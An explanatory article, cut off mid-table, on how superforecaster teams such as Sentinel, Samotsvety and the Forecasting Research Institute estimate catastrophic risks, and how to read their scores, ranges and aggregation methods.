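# Superforecaster teams on global catastrophic risks: their track records, their calibration, and how to read the ranges they publish

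## Who are the forecasting teams, and what do they publish about global catastrophes?

Sentinel is a small organisation that watches for early signs of global catastrophe and publishes a weekly newsletter, *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*. On 9 March 2026 its team of forecasters put the chance that China would launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan's main island before July at 0.5%, with a range of 0.2% to about 1% (Sempere, 2026). They considered the question because Chinese military aircraft had almost disappeared from the skies near Taiwan, with none on nine of the previous ten days, and some people online took this as a sign of an imminent attack. The forecasters thought that very unlikely. Some guessed that China was saving fuel during the war in Iran, others that it was making a gesture before a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. They put the chance of an invasion of any territory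 that Taiwan controls, including small islands such as Kinmen, at 0.8%, with a range of 0.6% to about 1%.

Sentinel is one of about half a dozen groups that estimate the probability of nuclear weapons use, pandemics, war and disasters involving AI. The groups rely heavily on superforecasters, people picked for their accuracy in scored forecasting contests.

### Where the word "superforecaster" comes from

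The term "superforecaster" comes from a forecasting tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, count more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions, on subjects such as a Greek exit from the eurozone. Five research groups competed on the same questions, and each could recruit forecasters and combine their answers as it liked. IARPA scored the groups, and any that missed the accuracy benchmarks had to leave. According to Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters* (2021), only the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led at the University of Pennsylvania, remained after two years.

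Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe how the project chose its elite. The first year began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, who had sat through about two hours of psychological and political tests. The researchers split them at random into twelve groups that differed in training and in whether people worked alone, in teams or in a prediction market. When the year ended they took the five best forecasters from each group, 60 people in all, and put them into five teams of twelve. The project calls this the top 2%. (Sixty out of 2,246 is nearer 3%, and since every group sent five, someone who came sixth in a strong group stayed out while a weaker forecaster from another group may have got in.)

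The project repeated the selection each year. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, recall that some of the experts they consulted expected a set of lucky winners to fall back to the average, while others thought able people would spur one another on. The superforecasters did not fall back in the second year, which is the main reason people still use the term.

Superforecasters were selected for their skill at answering short-range questions. Questions in the first two years stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Forecasters could revise as often as they wished and saw their scores as questions closed. Effort mattered too. Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters made 7.8 predictions per question, against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Superforecasters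 have therefore done well on questions about the next few months, with steady feedback and frequent revision. Their selection leaves open whether that skill carries over to events that may never happen, or to forecasts for the year 2100.

### The teams

The tournament team became a company, Good Judgment Inc., according to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*. It forecasts for partners and clients, who want the reasoning as well as the number. The company still selects forecasters by their record, but it now recruits from its public forecasting site, Good Judgment Open, instead of taking a fixed share of the participants in a randomised experiment. A recruitment notice that appears to be the company's own, quoted by Bayesian in *Will I (@Bayesian) be a superforecaster before 2027?*, asks candidates to forecast on at least 100 questions. The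 company then gives most weight to average accuracy per closed question, but also considers the quality of written comments and how well a person works with others. Recruits then serve a three-month probation.

Samotsvety is a group of forecasters that publishes reports at irregular intervals. It published an update on nuclear risk in October 2022 and, in January 2023, another on when advanced AI will arrive. Members met on a single day for the AI update, at the request of the research group Epoch. Samotsvety's forecasts cover periods from one month to a decade or more. Only seven forecasters contributed to its October 2024 table of possible catastrophes, and the write-up lists three to six probabilities for each item that the group judged by vote rather than by model.

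Sentinel describes its foresight team as top forecasters from Samotsvety, whose job is to alert an emergency response team when a risk looks high enough. Most questions in its weekly newsletter close within weeks or months, though a few run to 2028 or 2030. Sentinel attributes the numbers to "our forecasters" without saying how many contributed. Nuño Sempere, Vidur Kapur and Tolga Bilge are on Sentinel's team and were also among the seven people behind Samotsvety's 2024 table, so agreement between the two groups does not amount to two independent opinions.

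The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock co-founded, works on a different scale and much more slowly. It runs studies in which panels of subject specialists and skilled forecasters answer the same questions. *About FRI* lists AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk among the subjects. For *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, 110 domain experts (chosen for their knowledge of the subject, regardless of their forecasting record) and 41 superforecasters estimated the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. In 2022 FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which included forecasts for dates as late as 2100. Studies like these record what participants believed at the time, and nobody updates the forecasts from week to week.

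Metaculus runs a public forecasting site on which more than 11,000 questions have resolved, meaning that the outcome is known and the forecasts can be scored. It also hires out its best users as Pro Forecasters, assembling a team for each client and working to the client's timetable. For the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Pros updated forecasts through a respiratory disease season, and the agency received monthly reports. In July 2026, replying to a critic who had suggested that it picked whoever had done well recently, Metaculus stated that every Pro had at least 176 resolved questions, that the median Pro had over 900, and that by its own estimates all of them had ranked in the top 0.1% of the site. The standard has not always been described so strictly. *Forecasting Our World in Data*, a project on 30 measures of global development over the next century, reserved its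 private forecasting space for a small group from the top 2%.

The Swift Centre is a not-for-profit whose panel, according to UnHerd's *Swift Centre Forecasters*, includes Good Judgment Project superforecasters and people from finance. It tends to publish in response to news events. UnHerd reported that after an attack raised tensions between India and Pakistan, the centre asked its forecasters for rapid estimates of whether the two countries' forces would clash. It then asked how a clash would affect pharmaceutical exports, the Indus Water Treaty and the risk of nuclear war.

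### How to tell a good forecaster from a cautious one

A probability can also be expressed as odds, which are the probability divided by one minus itself. A 20% chance is 0.2/0.8, or odds of 1 to 4. Sentinel's 0.5% for Taiwan is 0.005/0.995, or 1 to 199. The odds nearly equal the probability when it is small, but become much larger than it as it approaches 100% (99% is odds of 99 to 1).

One forecast rarely shows how good a forecaster is, because an event with a 20% chance should happen about one time in five. Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts, which can be assessed for two separate qualities. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 10% of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 10% happen. Discrimination, which Mellers and colleagues call resolution, is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that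 happen than to events that don't.

The Brier score and the log score each summarize a forecaster's record as a single number. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, so lower is better. (Mellers and colleagues also add the squared error for the event not happening, which doubles every score, so their scale runs from 0 to 2.) The log score takes the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With the sign reversed, lower is again better, and the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

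Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, five of which happen. Anna knows only that about half of such events happen, so she answers 50% every time. Boris gives 80% to five events, four of which happen, and 20% to the other five, one of which happens. Clara sorts the events into the same two groups as Boris but gives probabilities much closer to 0% and 100%.

| Forecaster | Probabilities | Brier score | Log score (sign reversed) |
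|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% for all ten | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Boris | 80% for five, 20% for five | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Clara | 99% for Boris's likely five, 1% for the rest | 0.20 | 0.93 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated, since half of the events she gave a 50% chance happened, but her forecasts don't show which five to prepare for. Boris is just as well calibrated and can tell the events apart. Clara can tell them apart as well as Boris does, but the events she gives a 99% chance happen only 80% of the time. She still ranks ahead of Anna on the Brier score, but she ranks last on the log score because of two confident misses.

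The Brier score splits neatly into these parts. In the form that Mellers and colleagues use,

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability.

Variability depends on how often the events happen, not on the forecaster's skill. For example, rain is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson. In the ten-event case, variability is 0.25 for everybody. Boris has no calibration error and a resolution of 0.09, so his Brier score is 0.25 minus 0.09, or 0.16. Clara has the same resolution but a calibration error of about 0.036. If only one event in a hundred happens, variability drops to about 0.01, and a forecaster as uninformative as Anna can get a Brier score that looks excellent by answering 1% every time. This matters a great deal for catastrophes, because nearly all the published probabilities are low and nearly all the events don't happen.

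### Published estimates side by side

The numbers below are some of these groups' published estimates. The two nuclear estimates with the shortest horizons come from *Swift Centre*, a repost from the blog Astral Codex Ten that discusses Samotsvety's and the Swift Centre's forecasts together.

| Event | Horizon | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strike on London | one month | 0.02% | Samotsvety, in *Swift Centre* |
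| Hostile nuclear detonation in Europe | six months | 9.1% | Swift Centre, in *Swift Centre* |
| Full-scale Chinese invasion of Taiwan | under four months | 0.5% | Sempere, March 2026 |
| US civil war, no death toll specified | to 2030 | 1.6% | Sempere, April 2026 |
| US civil war, over a million deaths in one year | ten years | 0.92% | Samotsvety, October 2024 |
| Any war, over a million deaths in one year | ten years | 23% | Samotsvety, October 2024 |
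| Natural pandemic, over a million deaths in one year | ten years | 22% | Samotsvety, October 2024 |
| AI, over a million deaths in one year | ten years | 10% | Samotsvety, October 2024 |
| Human extinction through nuclear war | to 2100 | 0.074% | XPT superforecasters, 2022 |

All of Samotsvety's entries use the same threshold of more than a million direct deaths in any single year of the next ten. One forecaster noted that the war in Ukraine had killed about 200,000 people over two years, and another that the Rwandan genocide of 1994 killed about 800,000, so neither would have counted. Of the sixteen entries, "the unexpected" ranks third at 21% and a third world war is at 12%. The next entries are much lower, with climate change at 2.5%, accidents with biology or chemistry at 2.4% and biological weapons at 2.2%. Asteroids are at 0.02%. The entries overlap, so their probabilities can't simply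 be added. For example, a biological weapon that an AI invented and an army used in a third world war would count under all three headings.

The summary table gives a 23% chance of war, but the discussion further down lists five forecasts and an aggregate of 25%. The discussion probably leaves out a forecast. The range in the summary starts at 18%, lower than any of the five, and adding a sixth forecast of 18% brings the aggregate down to 23%. The same thing happens with a third world war, where the discussion has 15% and adding a forecast of 5% gives the 12% in the summary. The discrepancy is small, but with so few forecasters, one person can move the aggregate by two or three points.

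Forecasts from different teams are harder to compare. The two civil war estimates seem inconsistent because the one with the longer horizon has the lower probability. The million-death threshold probably explains most of this, but the estimates were also made eighteen months apart, and Sentinel's 1.6% is conditional on a pact among US states to elect the president by popular vote not taking effect.

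The 0.5% chance of an invasion of Taiwan covers only about 113 days, so it can't be compared directly with the 23% for a major war. If the risk stayed constant at that rate for ten years, it would add up to about 15%. In 2024, one Samotsvety forecaster also gave 15% for a conflict over Taiwan within the decade. That forecaster put the chance of such a conflict killing a million people in a year at around 40%, so Taiwan contributes about 6% to the war row.

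This kind of conversion only works if the risk is constant. If the Swift Centre's 9.1% chance of a nuclear detonation in Europe within six months held for every six-month period, the chance over ten years would be 85%. But the forecasters estimated the risk only for the coming six months, and their estimate doesn't imply that the risk will be the same in each of the nineteen half-years after that.

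## What does the range beside a probability mean?

Sentinel's 0.5% for an invasion of Taiwan came with a range of 0.2% to about 1%. In March 2026 a subscriber asked in the newsletter's comments whether such ranges covered the whole team or only the middle half. Sentinel replied that its aggregate is the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts, and that the range runs from the lowest individual forecast to the highest. So one forecaster put the chance of an invasion at 0.2% and another at about 1%.

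Other publishers print ranges that look like Sentinel's but mean something else. Suppose five forecasters give an event chances of 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.8% and 2.0%. Their median, or middle forecast, is 0.5%. A publisher could honestly print that median with a range of 0.1% to 2.0%, from the lowest forecast to the highest, or 0.3% to 0.8%, which covers the middle three. Neither range would show how unsure any one forecaster is.

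### The lowest and highest forecasts

The min–max range of the five forecasts is 0.1% to 2.0%. It includes every forecast, but only the lowest and highest determine it. If the most worried forecaster went from 2% to 10%, the range would become 0.1% to 10%, even if the other four forecasts stayed the same.

In April 2026, Sentinel's team forecast the chance of a US civil war by 2030 with and without the popular-vote pact among the states. Without the pact, Sempere reports an aggregate of 1.6%, with a range of 0.45% to 3.5%. With it, the aggregate rises only to 2%, but the range becomes 0.5% to 7%. The top of the range doubled because one forecaster went from 2.5% to 7%. Someone else must have given the earlier high of 3.5%.

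A single forecast can move the low end just as easily. Five of the six forecasters in the civil war row of Samotsvety's October 2024 table gave between 0.5% and 3%. The sixth gave 0.05%, so the published range starts ten times lower than it otherwise would. The problem is worse for very small probabilities, because a forecaster who thinks an idea is silly can always add another zero. One Samotsvety forecaster wrote "Unfalsifiable! I will add more zeros" about the chance that we live in a simulation and somebody switches it off. The lowest forecast in that row was "less than 0.001%", but the table shows the range as starting at 0.001%.

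The width also depends on how many people answer. Adding a forecaster can widen a min–max range but never narrow it. If a range widens from one week to the next, the team may disagree more, or one more person may have answered. It therefore matters whether Sentinel's forecasts come from just the newsletter's four authors or from a larger group, as another subscriber asked.

### The middle half

FRI usually shows the interquartile range, which runs from the 25th percentile of the individual forecasts to the 75th. For the five forecasters, that is 0.3% to 0.8%, and it stays the same when the most extreme forecaster moves from 2% to 10%. Statisticians have several conventions for finding quartiles in small groups, and another common one would give 0.2% to 1.4% for the original forecasts. The choice of convention hardly matters with a large panel.

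The range in FRI's survey of nuclear risk is easy to mistake for one of Sentinel's. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, report that the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people by 2045, with an interquartile range of 0.15% to 2.3%. About ten of the 41 superforecasters were below 0.15% and about ten were above 2.3%, whereas a min–max range would have included all of them.

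Some of those ten were probably far above it. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' answers was 5.3 percentage points, more than five times the median. A single forecast of 35% among forty forecasts of 1% would produce that. The experts disagreed more. Their median was 5%, their interquartile range was 1% to 18.5%, and their standard deviation was 18.4 points.

In the same study's charts, a box shows the middle half of the forecasts, and a thin line extends from it to cover what Williams and colleagues call the range minus outliers. They count a forecast as an outlier if it lies beyond either end of the box by more than one and a half times the box's length. For the superforecasters, the upper limit is about 5.5% and the lower limit is below zero, so only high forecasts can be outliers. Anyone who reads the thin line as the full range will therefore miss the panel's highest forecasts.

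The Forecasting Research Institute charted nuclear forecasts from its 2022 tournament, the XPT, in much the same way, with a box for the middle half and a label for the median. It also plotted each forecast as a dot, which is better than any range because the reader can see whether the forecasts form one cluster or two.

### How well a panel pins down its median

FRI also publishes error bars, which are 95% bootstrap confidence intervals for the median. They show how much the median might have changed if FRI had recruited different people from the same pool, not where most of the forecasts lie.

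To make such a range, an analyst draws five forecasts at random from the original five, putting each one back before drawing the next. One set might be 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 2.0% and 2.0%, which has a median of 0.5%. The analyst repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the medians.

With only five forecasters, the bootstrap interval can be calculated exactly. The median of a draw is 0.1% whenever at least three of the five picks are the lowest forecast, which happens 5.8% of the time. A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% of medians at the low end, so it starts at 0.1%. By the same arithmetic, it ends at 2.0%. The bootstrap interval is therefore identical to the min–max range, but only because the team is so small.

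The two differ more as a panel grows. The table compares the five forecasters with a panel of eighty that has the same median. The logarithms of the eighty forecasts are assumed to follow a bell curve with the same spread as the logarithms of the five forecasts.

| Range | Five forecasters | Eighty forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest to highest | 0.1% to 2.0% | about 0.03% to 7% |
| Middle half | 0.3% to 0.8% | about 0.2% to 1.1% |
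| 95% bootstrap interval for the median | 0.1% to 2.0% | about 0.4% to 0.7% |

The eighty forecasters disagree with one another as much as the five do, but their min–max range is much wider and their bootstrap interval much narrower. With thousands of forecasters, the bootstrap interval would shrink almost to a point, whether or not the median was close to the truth.

Bootstrap intervals are useful for comparing groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* sorts XPT participants into four groups by their accuracy on short-run questions and plots each group's median estimate of several risks by 2100. The error bars help a reader judge whether a gap between two groups could be due to chance, but they would be a poor guide to how dangerous the century is.

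Two Forecasting Research Institute studies of disease outbreaks show how easily readers can confuse the types of range. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* puts the median expert estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and the black lines on its chart are 95% confidence intervals for the median. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, also reports a median of 0.3%, for a slightly broader kind of outbreak in 2028, but it gives the 25th and 75th percentiles, which were 0.005% and 1%. The upper figure is 200 times the lower. A reader who compared this range with the black lines might conclude that one panel was much less sure than the other, but the two ranges measure different things.

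### Forecasters who agree can be wrong together

A 90% interval can be tested, because over many such intervals about nine in ten should contain the right answer. A min–max range can't be tested this way, because it doesn't specify how often it should contain the right answer. The outcome of a single event can't settle whether a range such as 0.1% to 2.0% was right either, since the event either happens or doesn't, and neither 0% nor 100% lies within that range.

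A min–max range would have a known chance of containing the true risk if the forecasters made their mistakes independently. If each of the five were equally likely to be too high or too low, all five would err in the same direction one time in sixteen, so the range would contain the true risk about 94% of the time. But if they had all relied on the same misleading history, and each had an 80% chance of being too low, all five would be too low about a third of the time, and the range would contain the true risk about 67% of the time. A publisher rarely knows which case is closer to the truth.

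Forecasters share a lot of information. In Samotsvety's discussion of a US civil war, three comments start from almost the same base rate, 0.33% to 0.4% a year, which amounts to one civil war in the country's history. If that is a poor starting point, all three are affected. Several other comments, on AI, biological weapons and a third world war, start from the Metaculus forecast at the time.

The XPT provides weak evidence of the same thing among superforecasters. Participants had to predict one another's answers to questions about events too far off to score, and superforecasters did this better than experts. Hadshar, writing with FRI, notes that their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. One possible reason is that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. If so, eighty of them may provide much less evidence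 than eighty people forecasting independently.

Discussion can also narrow a range without making it more accurate. Parry and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the results of a randomised trial of whether AI chatbots help novices with laboratory work. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with chatbots would complete three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters saw the results and each other's forecasts, then answered again. The middle half of their estimates of outbreak risk became much narrower. The trial results surely justified some of that narrowing, but the forecasters saw them at the same time as their colleagues' forecasts, so nobody can tell how much of it came from copying.

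People with different training can make the same mistake. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the XPT, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the AI experts had given 8.6%. Although these estimates differed almost fourfold, readers given a range covering both would still not have expected the result.

### One forecaster's own doubt

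Samotsvety's table has a column headed simply "Range", and a footnote gives it two meanings. Where the team pooled its members' judgments, the range runs from the lowest forecast to the highest. Where it used a model, the range is a 90% interval. (The footnote calls this a confidence interval, though it works as a credible interval, a range that the modeller thinks has a 90% chance of holding the unknown quantity.)

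That column gives the same range, 0.2% to 2%, for the chance that a financial crisis passes the table's million-death threshold and for the chance that a volcano does. For the financial crisis, the ends of the range are the lowest and highest of the four forecasts, which were 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.6% and 2%.

The volcano range reflects uncertainty about a rate rather than a difference of opinion among colleagues, but even this modelled range rests on judgment. Sempere, who wrote up the models, first guessed that between three and ten eruptions in the past 2,000 years would kill a million people if they happened today, which gives 1.5% to 5% a decade. He then worked from how often large eruptions occur and how likely they are to reach a big city or disrupt a wide area, and got only 0.094% to 0.48%. Because of this result, he decided the historical count was more like zero to four, or 0% to 2% a decade,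 and he settled on 0.2% to 2% as a judgment call.

One person's doubt about a probability can be much wider than the range of a team's forecasts. Three forecasters gave biological weapons 2%, 2% and 2.5%, so that row has one of the narrowest ranges in the table. But one comment describes a model of the rate based on a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 2,000, which is roughly what someone might believe after seeing a couple of such attacks in 2,000 years. The model gives a chance of 0.4% to 3% per decade, with an average of about 1.5%, while the team's forecasts span only 2% to 2.5%.

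Another forecaster admitted to swinging between 0.2% and 20% on AI, and wondered about taking the geometric mean, which is 2%. One of the six forecasts listed for AI is 2%. If it came from this forecaster, the table doesn't show that their own estimates varied by a factor of 100.

In the solar storm row, the published probability of 0.2% matches the average of the modelled distribution. The model combines a 4.1% to 11.3% chance per decade of a storm at least as large as the one in 1859 with a 0.01% to 10% chance that such a storm would kill a million people. Treating both ranges as 90% intervals on a logarithmic scale and multiplying them gives Samotsvety's published range of 0.00066% to 0.71%. The median of the resulting distribution is only about 0.02%. The average is ten times the median because the unlikely cases in which a storm would be very deadly contribute most of the risk.

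An average is the right way to summarize one person's uncertainty about a risk. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is negligible and a 10% chance that it is 2% should give the event a probability of about 0.2%. How to average several people's forecasts is a separate question.

### Ranges over an amount

Sometimes the numbers in brackets are dollar amounts rather than probabilities. In April 2026 Sempere reported an estimate of $78 billion for the damage from a cyberattack or cyber campaign over the following year, with a range of $10 billion to $300 billion. At a glance, this seems to be a forecast that an attack will happen and that its cost will fall in that range.

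The $78 billion is a 95th percentile, meaning that the damage has a 5% chance of exceeding it. Individual forecasters' figures for this percentile ranged from $10 billion to $300 billion, and $78 billion was the aggregate. Each figure already reflects that forecaster's uncertainty about how much damage there will be. The range shows how much the forecasters disagree about where the worst 5% of outcomes begins.

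The newsletter also gives "a median of $100B", which can't be the median damage. The same forecasters put the chance of more than $15 billion in damage at 14%, with a range of 5% to 25%. Even the most worried of them thought the damage would probably stay below $15 billion, so the median damage must be below that as well. The likeliest explanation is that $100 billion was the middle answer for the 95th percentile, while $78 billion was the geometric mean of the answers. A reader can catch this only by asking what each forecaster was estimating. (Plain slips happen too. For a stock market crash following a cyberattack, the summary gives a range of 1% to 3.5% and the main text 1% to 3%.)

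Amounts are easy to mistake for probabilities when they are given as percentages. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what would happen if somebody repeated the laboratory trial in 2030. The median forecast was that 11% of the novices in the chatbot group would succeed. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 8% to 15%, which is a range for the share of novices who would succeed, not for a probability.

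### What it means to be unsure of a probability

A forecast of 0.5% already expresses uncertainty about whether an event will happen, but a forecaster can also be uncertain about the 0.5%. One way to understand this is as uncertainty about the event's long-run rate. Suppose Dora and Emil both give a disaster a 0.5% chance of happening next year. Dora is sure that the risk is 0.5% every year. Emil thinks it is either 0.1% or 0.9% every year, and considers the two equally likely.

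Dora and Emil will get the same score for next year, whatever happens. But if the disaster happens, Dora will still give 0.5% for the year after, while Emil, now fairly sure that the higher rate is correct, will go up to 0.82%. If a century passes without a disaster, Emil will come down to about 0.35% and Dora will stay at 0.5%. Emil's "0.1% to 0.9%" is therefore informative, even though it doesn't change his forecast for next year.

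The historical record often leaves a lot of room for doubt like Emil's. XPT forecasters could not agree on how many nuclear catastrophes to count in the 77 years since 1945. Most counted none, because the tournament's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer. Others counted any hostile use of nuclear weapons, which gives one or two. One case in 77 years suggests a rate of about 1.3% a year. For zero cases, some forecasters used the "rule of three", which sets an upper limit by dividing three by the number of years. That gives 3.9%, so 77 years without a catastrophe are compatible with any annual risk from zero to almost 4%. The superforecasters' median of 4% for the whole period to 2100 works out at about 0.05% a year. They could not have derived a number that low from the record alone, so they had to rely on argument.

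For many one-off events there is no obvious long-run rate. Doubt about the probability can then mean how far the forecaster would move on learning something new. Williams and colleagues asked about this directly. The median superforecaster would multiply the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 6.7 on learning that a country had deliberately used a nuclear weapon before 2030, but saw only a 0.5% chance of that. News of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the risk, and superforecasters gave that a 19% chance. Someone who starts at 1% thus has a fair chance of moving to about 2% and a very small chance of moving to nearly 7%. A range of "1% to 7%" would hide how unequal those chances are. (The answers describe what people would believe after hearing the news, which may differ from what the event itself would cause.)

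Forecasts about AI depend on future news in the same way. Hadshar reports a median of 0.225% for human extinction through AI by 2100 among the 78 superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey to the XPT. The median was 1% for extinction by that date if AI that can cheaply replace human labour arrives by 2070, although that question did not specify AI as the cause.

Parry and colleagues could compare how forecasters responded to hypothetical and actual trial results. The forecasters raised their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028 to 1.3% when asked to suppose that half of the novices in a future trial would succeed. After the actual results showed no benefit from the chatbots, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 left them unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

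## How do individual judgments become the published number?

To produce a number such as Sentinel's 0.5% for Taiwan, someone words a question, forecasters answer it, often after discussing it, and a formula combines their answers. How each step is done usually shifts the result by a few percentage points on ordinary questions. For very unlikely events it can change the result tenfold or more, and in one survey asking the question differently changed it by a factor of several hundred thousand.

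### Asking for a very small number

FRI ran that survey to accompany the XPT. It recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a site for paid survey participants, and asked them to estimate the same risks. The median answer was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, a research director at FRI, says his first thought was that FRI could have just asked random people on the internet.

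FRI then surveyed the same pool of people again, this time showing them a list of ten events and their probabilities. The list included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People now answered by filling in the X in a "1-in-X" chance instead of giving a percentage. The median fell from 5% (1 in 20) to 1 in 15 million for extinction, a factor of 750,000, and from 2% (1 in 50) to 1 in 30 million for extinction through AI, a factor of 600,000.

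FRI changed the format and added the list at the same time, so nobody can tell which change had the larger effect. Karger's team later removed the least likely events from the list and found that several people had been picking the lowest number on it. They may only have meant "very unlikely". It is hard to believe that 1 in 15 million was anyone's considered estimate, since it would make extinction this century less likely than a given baby becoming president.

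Percentages can push estimates of small risks too high, because most people rarely use one below 1%. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of it causing human extinction at about 15%.

Reference events can also help. Karger asked the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million, then raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The actual figure is around 1 in 50,000. The comparison helped because lightning and stings are similar enough that the odds of dying from one are a clue to the odds of dying from the other. No event on FRI's list was a comparable clue to the chance of human extinction.

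At the time of the interview, FRI had not tried the list on superforecasters. The effect on them is probably much smaller, because they think in probabilities far more than the public does. But the public's estimate of extinction fell by almost six powers of ten, and even a tenth of that shift, measured in powers of ten, would divide a superforecaster's answer by about four, turning 1% into 0.26%. Karger told 80,000 Hours that an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov was finding that some ways of asking for low probabilities produced more accurate answers than others, though it had covered only a few hundred people.

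More is known about questions on ordinary quantities. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, controlled the information each person saw, so that every question had a correct answer. People could be highly accurate, but their accuracy depended strongly on how the researchers asked. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, compared two formats with 1,147 people, on questions such as how many roubles a dollar would buy on 31 May 2024. In the probability format, people divided 100% among fixed bands, such as 85 to 90 roubles. In the quantile format, the researchers fixed the percentages and people supplied the values, such as the exchange rate that the dollar had a 5% chance of being at or below.

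The quantile format was better at picking out good forecasters. With quantiles, people's accuracy in the first forecasting survey had a correlation of 0.58 with their accuracy in the last, compared with 0.26 for the probability format. Some people got confused, though, and gave quantiles in the wrong order. The correlations measure how consistently people score, and the format would need adapting for catastrophes because the five quantiles ran from 5% to 95%, so an outcome with a 0.5% chance lies beyond all of them. Researchers studying pandemic deaths would have to ask for something like the 99.5th percentile, which may be no easier to imagine than a probability of 0.5%.

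Rewarding accuracy on long-range questions is also difficult, because nobody will work harder today for $10 payable in 2100. FRI therefore asked people for their own beliefs on these questions without paying for accuracy, and separately paid them for predicting what superforecasters and experts would answer. Karger describes an earlier test of paying people to predict others' answers, which used questions that soon resolved and about 500 members of the public in each of three groups. Those paid for matching superforecasters did about as well as those paid for being right, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. But under this method, someone who is sure the superforecasters are wrong earns nothing by being right. FRI's report on the XPT relies mainly on the unpaid answers.

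### Talking it over

Discussion can make each forecaster better informed. One person may know a treaty's wording, another may have found a better base rate, and a third may notice that the question counts deaths in a single year. In the Good Judgment Project's randomised comparison, Mellers and colleagues found that people forecast more accurately in teams than alone.

Discussion also makes forecasters' errors more alike, so fewer of them cancel out when the forecasts are combined. Suppose each of five forecasters is typically wrong by a factor of three, in either direction. If their errors are unrelated, the geometric mean of their forecasts is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the factor is about 2.7, and adding a thousand more forecasters like them would hardly reduce it. A discussion that raised the correlation from zero to 0.8 would have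 to cut each person's typical error from a factor of three to about 1.7 just to keep the combined forecast as accurate as before.

The effect of group discussion on forecasts depends on how people talk. In *How to Make Better Forecasts and Decisions*, Armstrong argues against using face-to-face meetings for group forecasting. Participants in the XPT first gave their forecasts in private, which preserved a set of answers that the group had not yet influenced. They then held their discussions in writing on an online platform. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments, and FRI paid cash prizes to the winners.

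The quality of the debates varied a lot. Karger, who followed them as they happened, saw people accept that they had overlooked a key fact and change their forecasts. In other exchanges, an expert would cite the probabilities in *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster would reply that these were one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion would go no further.

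Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either the experts or the superforecasters towards the other group. The closest to an exception was the question on extinction through AI by 2100, where the experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger is wary of attributing even this change to the debate, because the news at the time may have reassured people about AI. Experts also dropped out more often than superforecasters, which makes changes between the start and the end harder to interpret.

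More agreement would not have shown that the answers had improved. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined expert panels whose questions had known answers and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well their panel performed.

How much closer the two sides came on AI depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. The difference roughly halved, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio fell only from 12 to 8. Anyone who combines a set of forecasts into one number faces the same choice.

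### The formulas

The table applies five common formulas to the forecasts of 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.8% and 2.0%. In the formulas, p is each forecast, o = p/(1 − p) is its odds, and n is the number of forecasters.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | the middle forecast | 0.50% |
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n | 0.74% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | 0.47% |
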